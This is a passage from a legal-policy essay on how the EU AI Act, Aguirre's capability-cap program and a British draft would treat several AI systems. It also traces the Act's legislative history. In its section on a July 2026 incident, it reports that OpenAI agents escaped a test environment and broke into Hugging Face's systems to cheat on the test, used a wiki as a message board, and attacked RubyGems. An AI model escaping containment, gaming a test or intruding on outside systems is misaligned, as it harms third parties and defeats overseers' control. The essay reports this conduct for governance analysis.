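The same developer has a better model that it doesn't sell, trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Staff in all three cities use an agent built on this model, and hundreds of copies of the agent are designing and running experiments to improve the next model.

Companies often use a model themselves before they release it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, treats whether the Act covers internal use as an open question but favors a broad reading.

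Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. This exclusion covers the training run and the early tests. In Pistillo's view, it stops applying once staff begin using the model for real work.

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development. The developer could argue that AI research is science. However, Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and this developer is doing research to improve its product.

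The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. That law limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exclusion would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the fault, but not an agent that redesigns a company's training methods.

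The analogy is helpful but rather loose. Pistillo concedes that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and that an idea from basic research can reach a product within a year. Still, a general-purpose model that hundreds of agents use to build commercial successors seems unlikely to qualify for an exclusion that requires a sole scientific purpose.

**Putting into service and placing on the market.** The Act does not cover the model merely because no exclusion applies. For AI systems, putting into service includes supply "for own use in the Union", and the agent in Dublin seems to qualify. That alone would trigger hardly any of the Act's duties for systems, because AI research is not a high-risk use.

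The important duties concern the model, and they depend on placing it on the market, which can mean supplying it for "use" as well as for distribution. Pistillo considers whether a company places a model on the market by using it in its own business. The wording might allow this reading, but it is doubtful because "placing on the market" would then mean almost the same as "putting into service".

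Recital 97 provides a stronger argument. A provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, as the developer has done in Dublin, should count as having placed the model on the market. But the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, although the case may depend on it. The European Commission makes the same distinction in its FAQ.

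So the dispute is about whether automated research is essential to the developer's product. The developer could argue that its customers would notice nothing if it switched off the internal model tomorrow. The Commission could reply that a company selling a new model every few months depends on the research that produces those models. This reply becomes more convincing as agents do more of the research.

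A court might also give Recital 97 little weight. Pistillo dismisses a different recital by citing EU case law under which a recital can't override an article. The developer could cite the same cases, because Article 2 requires placing on the market and the idea that internal integration is enough appears only in the recital.

The Code of Practice covers the whole life of a systemic-risk model, including its development before release. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. In the Model Report, a signatory must describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

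If the developer plans to release the internal model in spring, it should therefore already be managing the risks of using it, but if it has no plans to release the model, it can argue that the Code doesn't apply. Outsiders would have trouble checking the developer's plans, although the Model Report for the public agent might show that a stronger model is being used to improve the agent. California's law on frontier AI avoids this problem by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

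Aguirre's program would have barred the developer from training the model for any purpose, because the training took twice as much computation as the cap allows.

Under the British draft, the staff in London could go to prison for life if the agents do a substantial part of the research without people approving each important stage. Even with those approvals, the staff might be improving a precursor skill.

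### A small open-weight agent

A start-up in Tallinn publishes a model with 24 billion parameters, trained on 12 trillion tokens using about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download the parameters (the model's "weights"), along with a program that gives the model a browser and a command line. The resulting agent can finish office jobs that take a person an hour, though usually less well than an expert. It can also break into servers that lack security updates.

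The model is general-purpose under the Act but falls well below the systemic-risk threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines also cover exemptions for open-source models. The start-up doesn't have to prepare the usual technical documentation if its license and disclosures qualify, but it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The bans and transparency duties continue to apply to the agent.

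The rules for models don't require the start-up to test how well the agent hacks. The Commission could designate the model only if it found the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the leading models, which would be hard to show for a model this far behind. Even if the Commission did designate it, a recall would not reach the copies already downloaded.

Under Aguirre's program, the agent is strong in generality and, because it comes with its tools, in autonomy. It is not strong in intelligence, so it belongs in tier 2. The start-up would have to register before training and obtain independent audits and approval of a safety case before release. Approval could be difficult to get, because users can remove a downloadable model's safeguards. A model of the same size that reached expert level two years later would belong in tier 3, but the Act's presumption would still not apply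 to it.

The British draft has no minimum size. If the start-up were in Manchester, further work that made the agent a better hacker could be a crime, even if the aim was only to improve its programming. The start-up could argue that attacking badly maintained servers is no sign of approaching superintelligence. Whether that defence worked would depend largely on regulations that the Home Secretary has not written.

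### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on two of the company's models, including its flagship, Sol, broke into another company during an internal cybersecurity test. According to Stan, they got out of the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on the test. The incident combines two features of the invented cases, since it involved frontier agents but happened during testing.

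The duties for systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025, though the Commission could not yet enforce them. Article 55 required OpenAI to assess and mitigate the risk of such an attack and to report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An accident involving only an unreleased model would be much easier to treat as research outside the Act, even if it did the same damage.

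Under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, a company has five days to make its first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the company must report what it knows by then and record what is missing. A complete report also covers related patterns, such as near misses.

OpenAI did inform the Commission, but accounts of the timing conflict. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed their incidents privately before they became public. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The official was in a better position to know what the Commission had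 received. But neither account gives the date of OpenAI's disclosure, so they don't show whether it met the five-day deadline.

Two other incidents came to light in September:

- On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission confirmed two days later that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when.
- On 11 September, researchers described a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew about the attack and was in contact with the company.

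The missing RubyGems report does not prove a breach of the Act, because the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. However, an attack in May looks like part of the kind of pattern that a complete report on the July break-in should mention, if OpenAI knew about it by then.

Also on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. The Commission did not announce that it planned to use these powers.

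The Commission's next known step was milder. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organizations. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had sent the two companies information requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. In November, the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

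A capability restriction would have applied much earlier. If regulators had judged the models strong in all three properties, Aguirre's program would have required OpenAI to get a safety and security plan approved before training. Regulators might have rejected the plan, or insisted on a test environment with no internet access. If the break-in had still happened, Hugging Face could have claimed damages without proving that OpenAI had been careless.

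If OpenAI had done the work in Britain, the British draft could have made it a crime to train the models to hack without human help. The American bill would have banned OpenAI from even possessing the models if their hacking ability counted as a precursor to superintelligence.

These rules would have restricted the models before anyone knew the test environment was faulty. The AI Act also imposed duties beforehand, but it left OpenAI to judge whether the test was safe enough. A strict limit would probably have prevented the break-in more reliably, but it would also have removed everything useful the models could do.

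It would still not have removed the need for dangerous tests. Regulators can't enforce a limit on hacking without finding out how well models hack, and the most direct way is to have them attempt it. Developers would have to run such tests throughout training and stop as a model approached the limit. The models would be weaker than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but the tests would still need secure containment.

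### The six cases side by side

The table adds the companion chatbot, the city's ranking of benefit claimants and the protein model ESM3. The British column assumes that any development takes place in Britain. The tiers are judgments based on Aguirre's definitions, and a regulator might place some systems differently.

| System | AI Act | Aguirre's program | British draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot that exploits loneliness | Probably banned | Probably tier 1; may need a safety case | Sale allowed; training it to manipulate people better might be an offence |
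| Ranking of benefit claimants | Banned, if it counts as an AI system | Probably tier 0; no conditions | No offence |
| ESM3 | Probably no systemic-risk duties | Tier 1; may need a safety case | Probably no offence, because a person directs the work |
| Frontier agent on public sale | Allowed, with systemic-risk duties | Tier 3; blocked until its developer can prove control | Sale allowed; improving its hacking could be an offence |
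| Stronger model used internally | Disputed; perhaps no model duties unless released | Tier 4; prohibited | An offence if agents direct the AI research |
| Small open-weight agent | Allowed, with light duties | Tier 2; registration, safety case and audits | Possession allowed; improving its hacking might be an offence |

The AI Act deals best with the chatbot and the system that ranks claimants, which harm people without being especially capable. It largely fails to cover the small agent's hacking ability and the biological risks of ESM3, and it may not cover the internal model at all. It also regulates some systems unnecessarily. The provider of a weak model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has systemic-risk duties unless it can persuade the Commission to remove them. Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose agent could be classified as high-risk because of careless wording in a brochure,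 even if no customer ever used it to rank job applicants.

Aguirre's program would apply to the internal model before it is built and to the small agent despite its size. It would do little for the families who lose their housing benefit, because a crude ranking system has none of the three properties. It would also impose needless restrictions, mostly on ordinary uses of powerful systems. A dentist could not use a frontier agent even just to send invoices, and a student who wanted to publish a modest agent would need audits that cost more than training it.

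The British draft also takes no account of the claimant ranking, and it misses systems that make a human attacker more dangerous without acting independently. If an expert used ESM3 to design a pathogen, the expert would be the main source of danger, but the draft covers only systems that can do the work unaided. It could also criminalize researchers who train agents for defensive security work.

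## Why the EU chose uses and compute

The European Commission decided to regulate uses of AI before it drafted the Act. Its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence of 19 February 2020 aimed to increase the use of AI in Europe and to address the risks of "certain uses of this new technology". An application would generally be high-risk only if it was used in a sensitive sector and in a way likely to cause significant harm. Health care was a sensitive sector, but a hospital's appointment system would stay outside the rules because a fault in it would not normally endanger anyone. Recruitment and remote biometric identification would count as high-risk in any sector.

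In a companion report on safety and liability, the Commission had already warned about autonomy, saying that a product that keeps learning may behave in ways its manufacturer did not foresee. It suggested new risk assessments and human oversight throughout the product's life. Both measures leave the manufacturer to manage autonomy, and the final Act took the same approach four years later.

### The product-safety model

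The Commission published its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act's system of checks follows existing EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and machinery. Under that law, a manufacturer states what a product is for, checks it against the legal requirements and puts the CE mark on it. This works well for a product with a single use, such as a lift, but less well for a general-purpose model.

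In its impact assessment for the proposal, the Commission compared five options, ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. It rejected the label as too weak and the universal requirements as too costly for harmless software. It chose mandatory rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It estimated that compliance would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. None of the five options would have banned systems for being too autonomous or too general, so the Commission did not estimate what such a ban would cost or prevent.

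The Commission's concern for fundamental rights also led it to focus on particular uses. It listed "autonomous behaviour" among the features of AI that can harm people's rights, along with opacity, complexity and dependence on data. But it looked for harm in specific situations, such as a camera that identifies a demonstrator or a program that rejects a job applicant. All four bans in the 2021 proposal covered practices: subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, and live face recognition by police.

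The legal basis also mattered, because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The European Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonize national laws to make the single market work. The Commission explains in its FAQ that differing national rules on AI could have fragmented that market, and that a lack of trust could have slowed AI adoption. A separate treaty article on data protection supports some of the rules on police use of biometrics.

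The Act's single-market purpose could make it hard for one EU country to defend a tool-only law. According to the Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. If the Dutch parliament banned highly autonomous general-purpose agents next year, their providers could argue in court that the ban conflicted with EU law. The Netherlands would probably have to justify the ban on other grounds, such as national security.

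The Commission also wanted a definition of AI that would still apply as technology changed. Its 2021 definition covered software made with any of the techniques listed in an annex, including machine learning and some ordinary statistics, and did not require autonomy. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, added "elements of autonomy" to the definition in 2022 to keep simpler software out of the law. In the final text, autonomy is also one of the Article 7 criteria for adding a use to the high-risk list, together with people's ability to override the system.

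### How general-purpose AI entered the law

Generality was absent from the 2021 proposal. Lawmakers disagreed for more than two years about how to deal with it.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Draft by Slovenia, which then chaired the Council | Outside the rules until someone gives it a regulated use |
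| December 2022 | Council's negotiating position | Adapted high-risk requirements, unless the provider excludes all high-risk uses |
| June 2023 | Parliament's negotiating position | Duties for every "foundation model" |
| October 2023 | Drafts by Spain, which then chaired the Council | Heavier duties for very capable or very widely used AI |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more above 10^25 FLOP |

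The Future of Life Institute began lobbying on the proposal in 2021. Its best-known recommendations were to bring general-purpose systems into the law and to widen the ban on manipulation. The institute pointed out that a single flaw in a large model could spread to every product built on it. Under the Commission's text, the companies using the model would have had to deal with the flaw, even though perhaps only the model's developer could have fixed it. The institute, which Aguirre now directs, was therefore asking for duties on developers, much less than his later program demands.

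*Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 partly reflected this view, since it let providers avoid the requirements by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. Providers of general-purpose agents can do much the same under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026.

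OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted that position. Within months, many members of the European Parliament had used a general-purpose system, and it was much harder to defend leaving responsibility for such systems to the developers' customers. The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It wanted developers of every foundation model (its term for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) to reduce foreseeable risks and involve independent experts in testing.

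The Parliament wanted the new AI Office to issue guidelines on what counts as a "large training run" and to keep a record of such runs. This was an early form of the later compute threshold, but the Parliament meant it only for monitoring, not for deciding which models had duties.

Negotiations among the Parliament, the Council and the Commission opened on the day of the Parliament's vote, with a second round planned for 18 July, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs call on Commission to involve Parliament in work on global rules*. By October, Euractiv reported, the Spanish government was proposing tiers of duties. The most demanding would apply to "very capable" foundation models, which officials might identify by their training computation. Another tier would cover systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. The threshold of 10,000 business users remains in Annex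 XIII of the Act, where it helps the Commission decide whether to designate a model.

### The November dispute and the December agreement

France, Germany and Italy objected to the tiers in November 2023, and their opposition to binding rules for foundation models ended a negotiating meeting early on 10 November. In a joint paper, which Reuters reported on 18 November, they argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and that the Act should regulate applications. They proposed that developers of foundation models publish "model cards" describing what their models could do and follow a code of conduct, at first without sanctions.

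Two of the governments had young companies to protect. France had Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should return to its origins in product safety. After the agreement, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe was going to regulate things it would no longer produce or invent.

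Negotiators agreed on rules for models early in the final round of talks, which ended on 8 December. The three governments got a code of practice, but the law also imposed binding duties. The Parliament got duties for every general-purpose model, though lighter ones than it had wanted, and the heavier duties applied only to models with systemic risk. Verfassungsblog (2024) noted that opposition from the three governments could still have blocked the law after the agreement. They gave way, and the member states' ambassadors endorsed the text unanimously on 2 February 2024.

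### Where 10^25 came from

The published legislative texts do not identify who proposed 10^25 FLOP. Spain had put training computation into its October drafts and, according to press reports, left the exact threshold to the Commission. The number seems to have first appeared in the compromise texts of late November and early December. The official record is therefore not enough to support claims that the Parliament, the Commission or a particular company chose it.

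The reasons for setting the threshold at 10^25 FLOP are clearer. In a question-and-answer document published after the agreement, the Commission said that models trained with more computation tend to be more powerful, and that the threshold would cover the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

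Negotiators appear to have set the threshold of 10^25 FLOP so that it fell just below the leading models. They did not publish a calculation showing that some danger begins there. Under Recital 111, on the European Commission's site, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of generality, capability and systemic risk, but the recital includes no test for whether 10^25 qualifies. A company that has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP can't look up which dangerous ability led lawmakers to choose that threshold.

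In the United States, President Joe Biden had set a higher threshold in Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much, so the order was aimed at the next generation, while the EU's threshold covered models already in use. Neither threshold limited how much compute a company could use. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the EU's threshold stayed in place.

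Unlike the EU's Act, the American order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Training the largest version of ESM3, a family of protein models, probably took about ten times as many. Its developer would have had to report it to the US government, but probably has no systemic-risk duties under the Act.

### Explanations for the missing ban

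Scholars most often explain the choice by timing. The Act predates the wide use of AI agents, as Gardhouse and colleagues stress, and its rules for models were added late. This accounts for the Act's structure. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the most capable language models could write a plausible paragraph but could not book a train ticket, and few officials would have thought it urgent to ban autonomous general systems.

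This explanation accounts less well for the choices of December 2023. By then hobbyists had built programs such as AutoGPT, which let a language model set its own subtasks and carry them out, though usually badly. In November the EU had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Negotiators put almost the same words into Recital 110 of the Act, which also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The negotiators knew about the possibility of losing control and made developers responsible for managing it.

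The Digital Omnibus gave lawmakers another opportunity to change the Act. In its November 2025 proposal, the European Union described the amendments as technical and saw no policy options worth comparing in an impact assessment. The proposal did not change the bans in Article 5. Parliament and the Council added the bans on sexual images during the negotiations, although Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had considered existing laws sufficient, as Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reported. Lawmakers could therefore change Article 5 in 2026, and they used the opportunity to address a harm that already had victims. Agents were common by then, so the old timing argument no longer applied.

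The EU's power to regulate the internal market, now in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, can support bans. In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on selling snus, a tobacco placed under the lip, because national laws on it differed and an EU rule would remove the resulting obstacle to trade. The AI Act's bans also rest largely on Article 114. A ban on selling AI systems above some level of autonomy could probably use the same basis if member states had begun to pass conflicting laws on such systems.

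A ban on training would be harder to justify as a single-market measure. A company that trains a model for its own research may not be selling anything, so the EU would have to explain how stopping it helps the single market. The Court annulled a ban on tobacco advertising in 2000 partly because parts of it, such as the ban on posters, did little for trade between countries. The EU could argue that a trained model is easy to copy and sell, which makes training part of the market. It is uncertain whether judges would accept this, and I know of no court that has considered the question in an AI case.

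The Act's restrictions also have to be proportionate. According to the 2025 proposal, the Act restricts the freedom to conduct a business and the freedom of the arts and sciences only to the minimum extent necessary. A ban on highly capable systems would restrict both freedoms far more. EU law permits precautions before the science is settled, but in a 2002 case about antibiotics in animal feed, the EU's lower court required more than a purely hypothetical risk. To justify a ban, lawmakers would have needed a serious assessment of the danger from autonomous general systems, which the 2021 impact assessment did not contain.

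These difficulties are real, but they come from later legal analysis. The main legislative documents do not describe a capability ban that lawyers considered and rejected. The law probably influenced which ideas officials thought of more than it stopped them from adopting one they wanted.

The EU documents explicitly accept computation as an approximation of capability. There was no accepted test of autonomy or generality, which is a good reason to use computation as the trigger for duties. But the lack of a test can't explain why the Act has no ban based on capability, because lawmakers could have used the same computation threshold as a cap. Aguirre later proposed a cap at a higher threshold.

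**Industrial interests.** Europe's fear of falling behind in AI is older than the Act. Ulnicane's *Artificial intelligence in the European Union* describes it as one of the EU's main early concerns and cites a McKinsey report prepared for a 2017 summit of EU leaders. In June 2023, more than 150 executives, including some from Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter warning that the Parliament's text would harm European competitiveness. In their joint paper, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed even binding duties for developers.

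Those governments would surely have fought a ban. The threshold also left Europe's own developers outside the systemic-risk class at first, since none was then known to have trained a model with that much computation. The Commission's stated wish to cover the most advanced models, which were American, is a simpler explanation for the number than a wish to spare European developers. Industrial interests explain the lighter duties for smaller models quite well, but they explain the absence of a ban only indirectly, by making one unattractive to propose.

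The experts who advised the Commission disagreed about loss of control from the start. In a footnote to its April 2019 ethics guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on AI mentioned superintelligence and artificial general intelligence as possible long-term concerns, but added that many people considered them unrealistic. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted a warning about human extinction from AI in her annual speech to the Parliament. Her main suggestion was an international panel of scientists to assess the risks, modelled on the one for climate change.

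I find the early choice of a product-safety model the most persuasive link between the five explanations, though none of them includes it in exactly those terms.

The Commission decided to regulate AI systems by their intended use, which left manufacturers to consider autonomy and generality in their risk assessments. Lawmakers later added duties to that structure without reconsidering it. This explanation is an inference from the order of events, since no official document gives it as the reason.

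### Whether anyone proposed a capability ban

In their official negotiating positions, none of the three institutions proposed banning systems for their autonomy, generality or overall capability. Members of the Parliament's committees tabled more than 3,000 amendments, so an individual member may have suggested a similar ban, but the Parliament's final text did not include one.

The proposal closest to a capability limit came before the White Paper. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the High-Level Expert Group, was responsible for drafting "red lines" for AI in Europe. In a 2019 article in the newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, he wrote that the list included lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. By his account, industry representatives and some other members insisted on removing the phrase "red lines",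 and the published guidelines used "critical concerns" instead. The Act later banned social scoring but not uncontrollable AI.

In March 2023, during the negotiations, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Twelve members of the Parliament who were working on the Act replied in April. They shared some of the concerns, rejected the more alarmist statements and asked von der Leyen and Biden to call a world summit. They also promised rules for powerful AI within the Act, but the Parliament never made the pause part of its position.

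EU institutions do accept limits on autonomy in narrower fields. In 2018 the Parliament called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which the Act can't provide because it excludes military systems. The EU's data protection law also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. A bank may therefore need a human to review a refused loan, even if its software is simple. In both cases, EU institutions object to a machine making an important decision alone, whatever else it can do.

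### Arguments for and against the EU's choice

A capability limit written in 2021 would probably have soon become outdated. GPT-3 was the best-known language model then, and lawmakers worried about general systems might have set the limit slightly above it. A few years later, that limit would have banned ordinary programs for translating letters and correcting code. Duties are easier to adjust, and the Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law.

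Letting companies sell models in Europe also gives the EU information, because developers that do so have to document their models and answer the AI Office's questions. If the EU banned a model, its developer could train it elsewhere with no duty to tell the AI Office anything, and an agent running in Texas could still break into a server in Lyon. Rules on use also suited the harms that concerned the Commission in 2021, such as biased hiring and intrusive surveillance, because even crude software can cause them.

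One argument against the EU's choice is that product safety law assumes the first accident will be small enough to learn from. If a toaster catches fire, the manufacturer can recall the rest and make the next model safer. But an AI system that escaped human control might copy itself or disable the people trying to stop it, and a recall order would then come too late. Maxime Fournes, who leads the campaign group PauseAI, told members of the European Parliament in February 2026 that the Act was not designed for the danger from a race to superintelligence, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. The legislative history supports his claim about the Act's design, whatever the size of the danger.

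EU law already had a stricter system, the one for medicines. A company can't sell a new medicine in the EU until regulators have approved it, and it needs permission even to test the medicine on people. In December 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, recommended learning from the American version of this system when regulating foundation models. A similar system for AI would resemble the approvals in Aguirre's program more than a flat ban. But nobody has a test for loss of control that is as reliable as a clinical trial. Regulators might approve dangerous models because of a bad test, or refuse every model because no test was good enough.

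On balance, the original decision is easier to defend than the failure to reconsider it. In 2021 the Commission designed rules for the systems that existed at the time. By 2026 lawmakers had far more evidence about autonomous agents, but they amended the Act without assessing whether the most capable ones should need approval before training or release.

### Later positions on advanced AI

Some members of the Parliament have since moved closer to supporting limits on development. At the meeting in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont spoke of growing political momentum towards a moratorium, and Brando Benifei called loss of control a real threat. Ondřej Kolář warned that something terrible might happen if lawmakers did not regulate the pace of development. These remarks come from PauseAI's account, which is organized around the group's own demand for a pause. They show some sympathy for the idea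 among individual politicians, but not majority support.

Fournes also argued that the EU has practical influence over other countries. The Dutch company ASML, which uses German optics, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Europe could in theory restrict exports of these machines to support a limit on training, if the Dutch government agreed and was prepared for American and Chinese retaliation.

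The Parliament as a whole has turned to international agreements. In a draft resolution dated 25 March 2026, *σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (on the institutional aspects of AI), the Greek member Emmanouil Kefalogiannis compared AI with nuclear technology in the mid-20th century and called for a dedicated global convention or treaty. He wrote that a global framework should aim to prevent systemic risks and ensure democratic accountability. Members of national parliaments discussed a possible convention with the Parliament's constitutional affairs committee on 14 April, as announced in the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026). In September, Benifei told Euronews that the EU had "the power" to lead on a treaty (*EU has 'the power' to lead on 'global treaty on AI'*, 2026).

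The Parliament adopted the resolution on 12 November 2026 by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The resolution calls for the EU to lead work on an international agreement, similar to those on nuclear non-proliferation, covering technologies that affect security and society worldwide. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) reports that the Parliament also wants safeguards that do not unnecessarily hamper innovation or competitiveness. Most of the resolution covers other matters, including elections, the use of AI in EU institutions and a proposed AI observatory within the Parliament.

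The nuclear comparison could lead towards limits on AI capability. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons for any purpose and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear materials. A similar AI treaty might forbid certain systems and inspect large data centers. But the treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, and it protects peaceful nuclear energy. A government could cite it to justify letting the United States and China keep their most powerful systems while everyone else went without. Press accounts of the resolution mention neither superintelligence nor a ban on any level of capability. It is an own-initiative resolution, so it does not bind the Commission.

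The EU's existing international commitment is much milder. The Parliament voted 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, to consent to the EU joining the Council of Europe's convention on AI (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how capable an AI system may be.

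The Commission continues to rely on the Act. After the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Virkkunen said the Act provides safeguards against hostile actors who want to exploit AI (Borak, 2026, *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*). Her statement was about people misusing AI and did not address superintelligence. In September, a Commission spokesperson went further and warned that the Commission could recall models, but it already has the power to do so. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed a ban on superintelligence or a cap on training computation.
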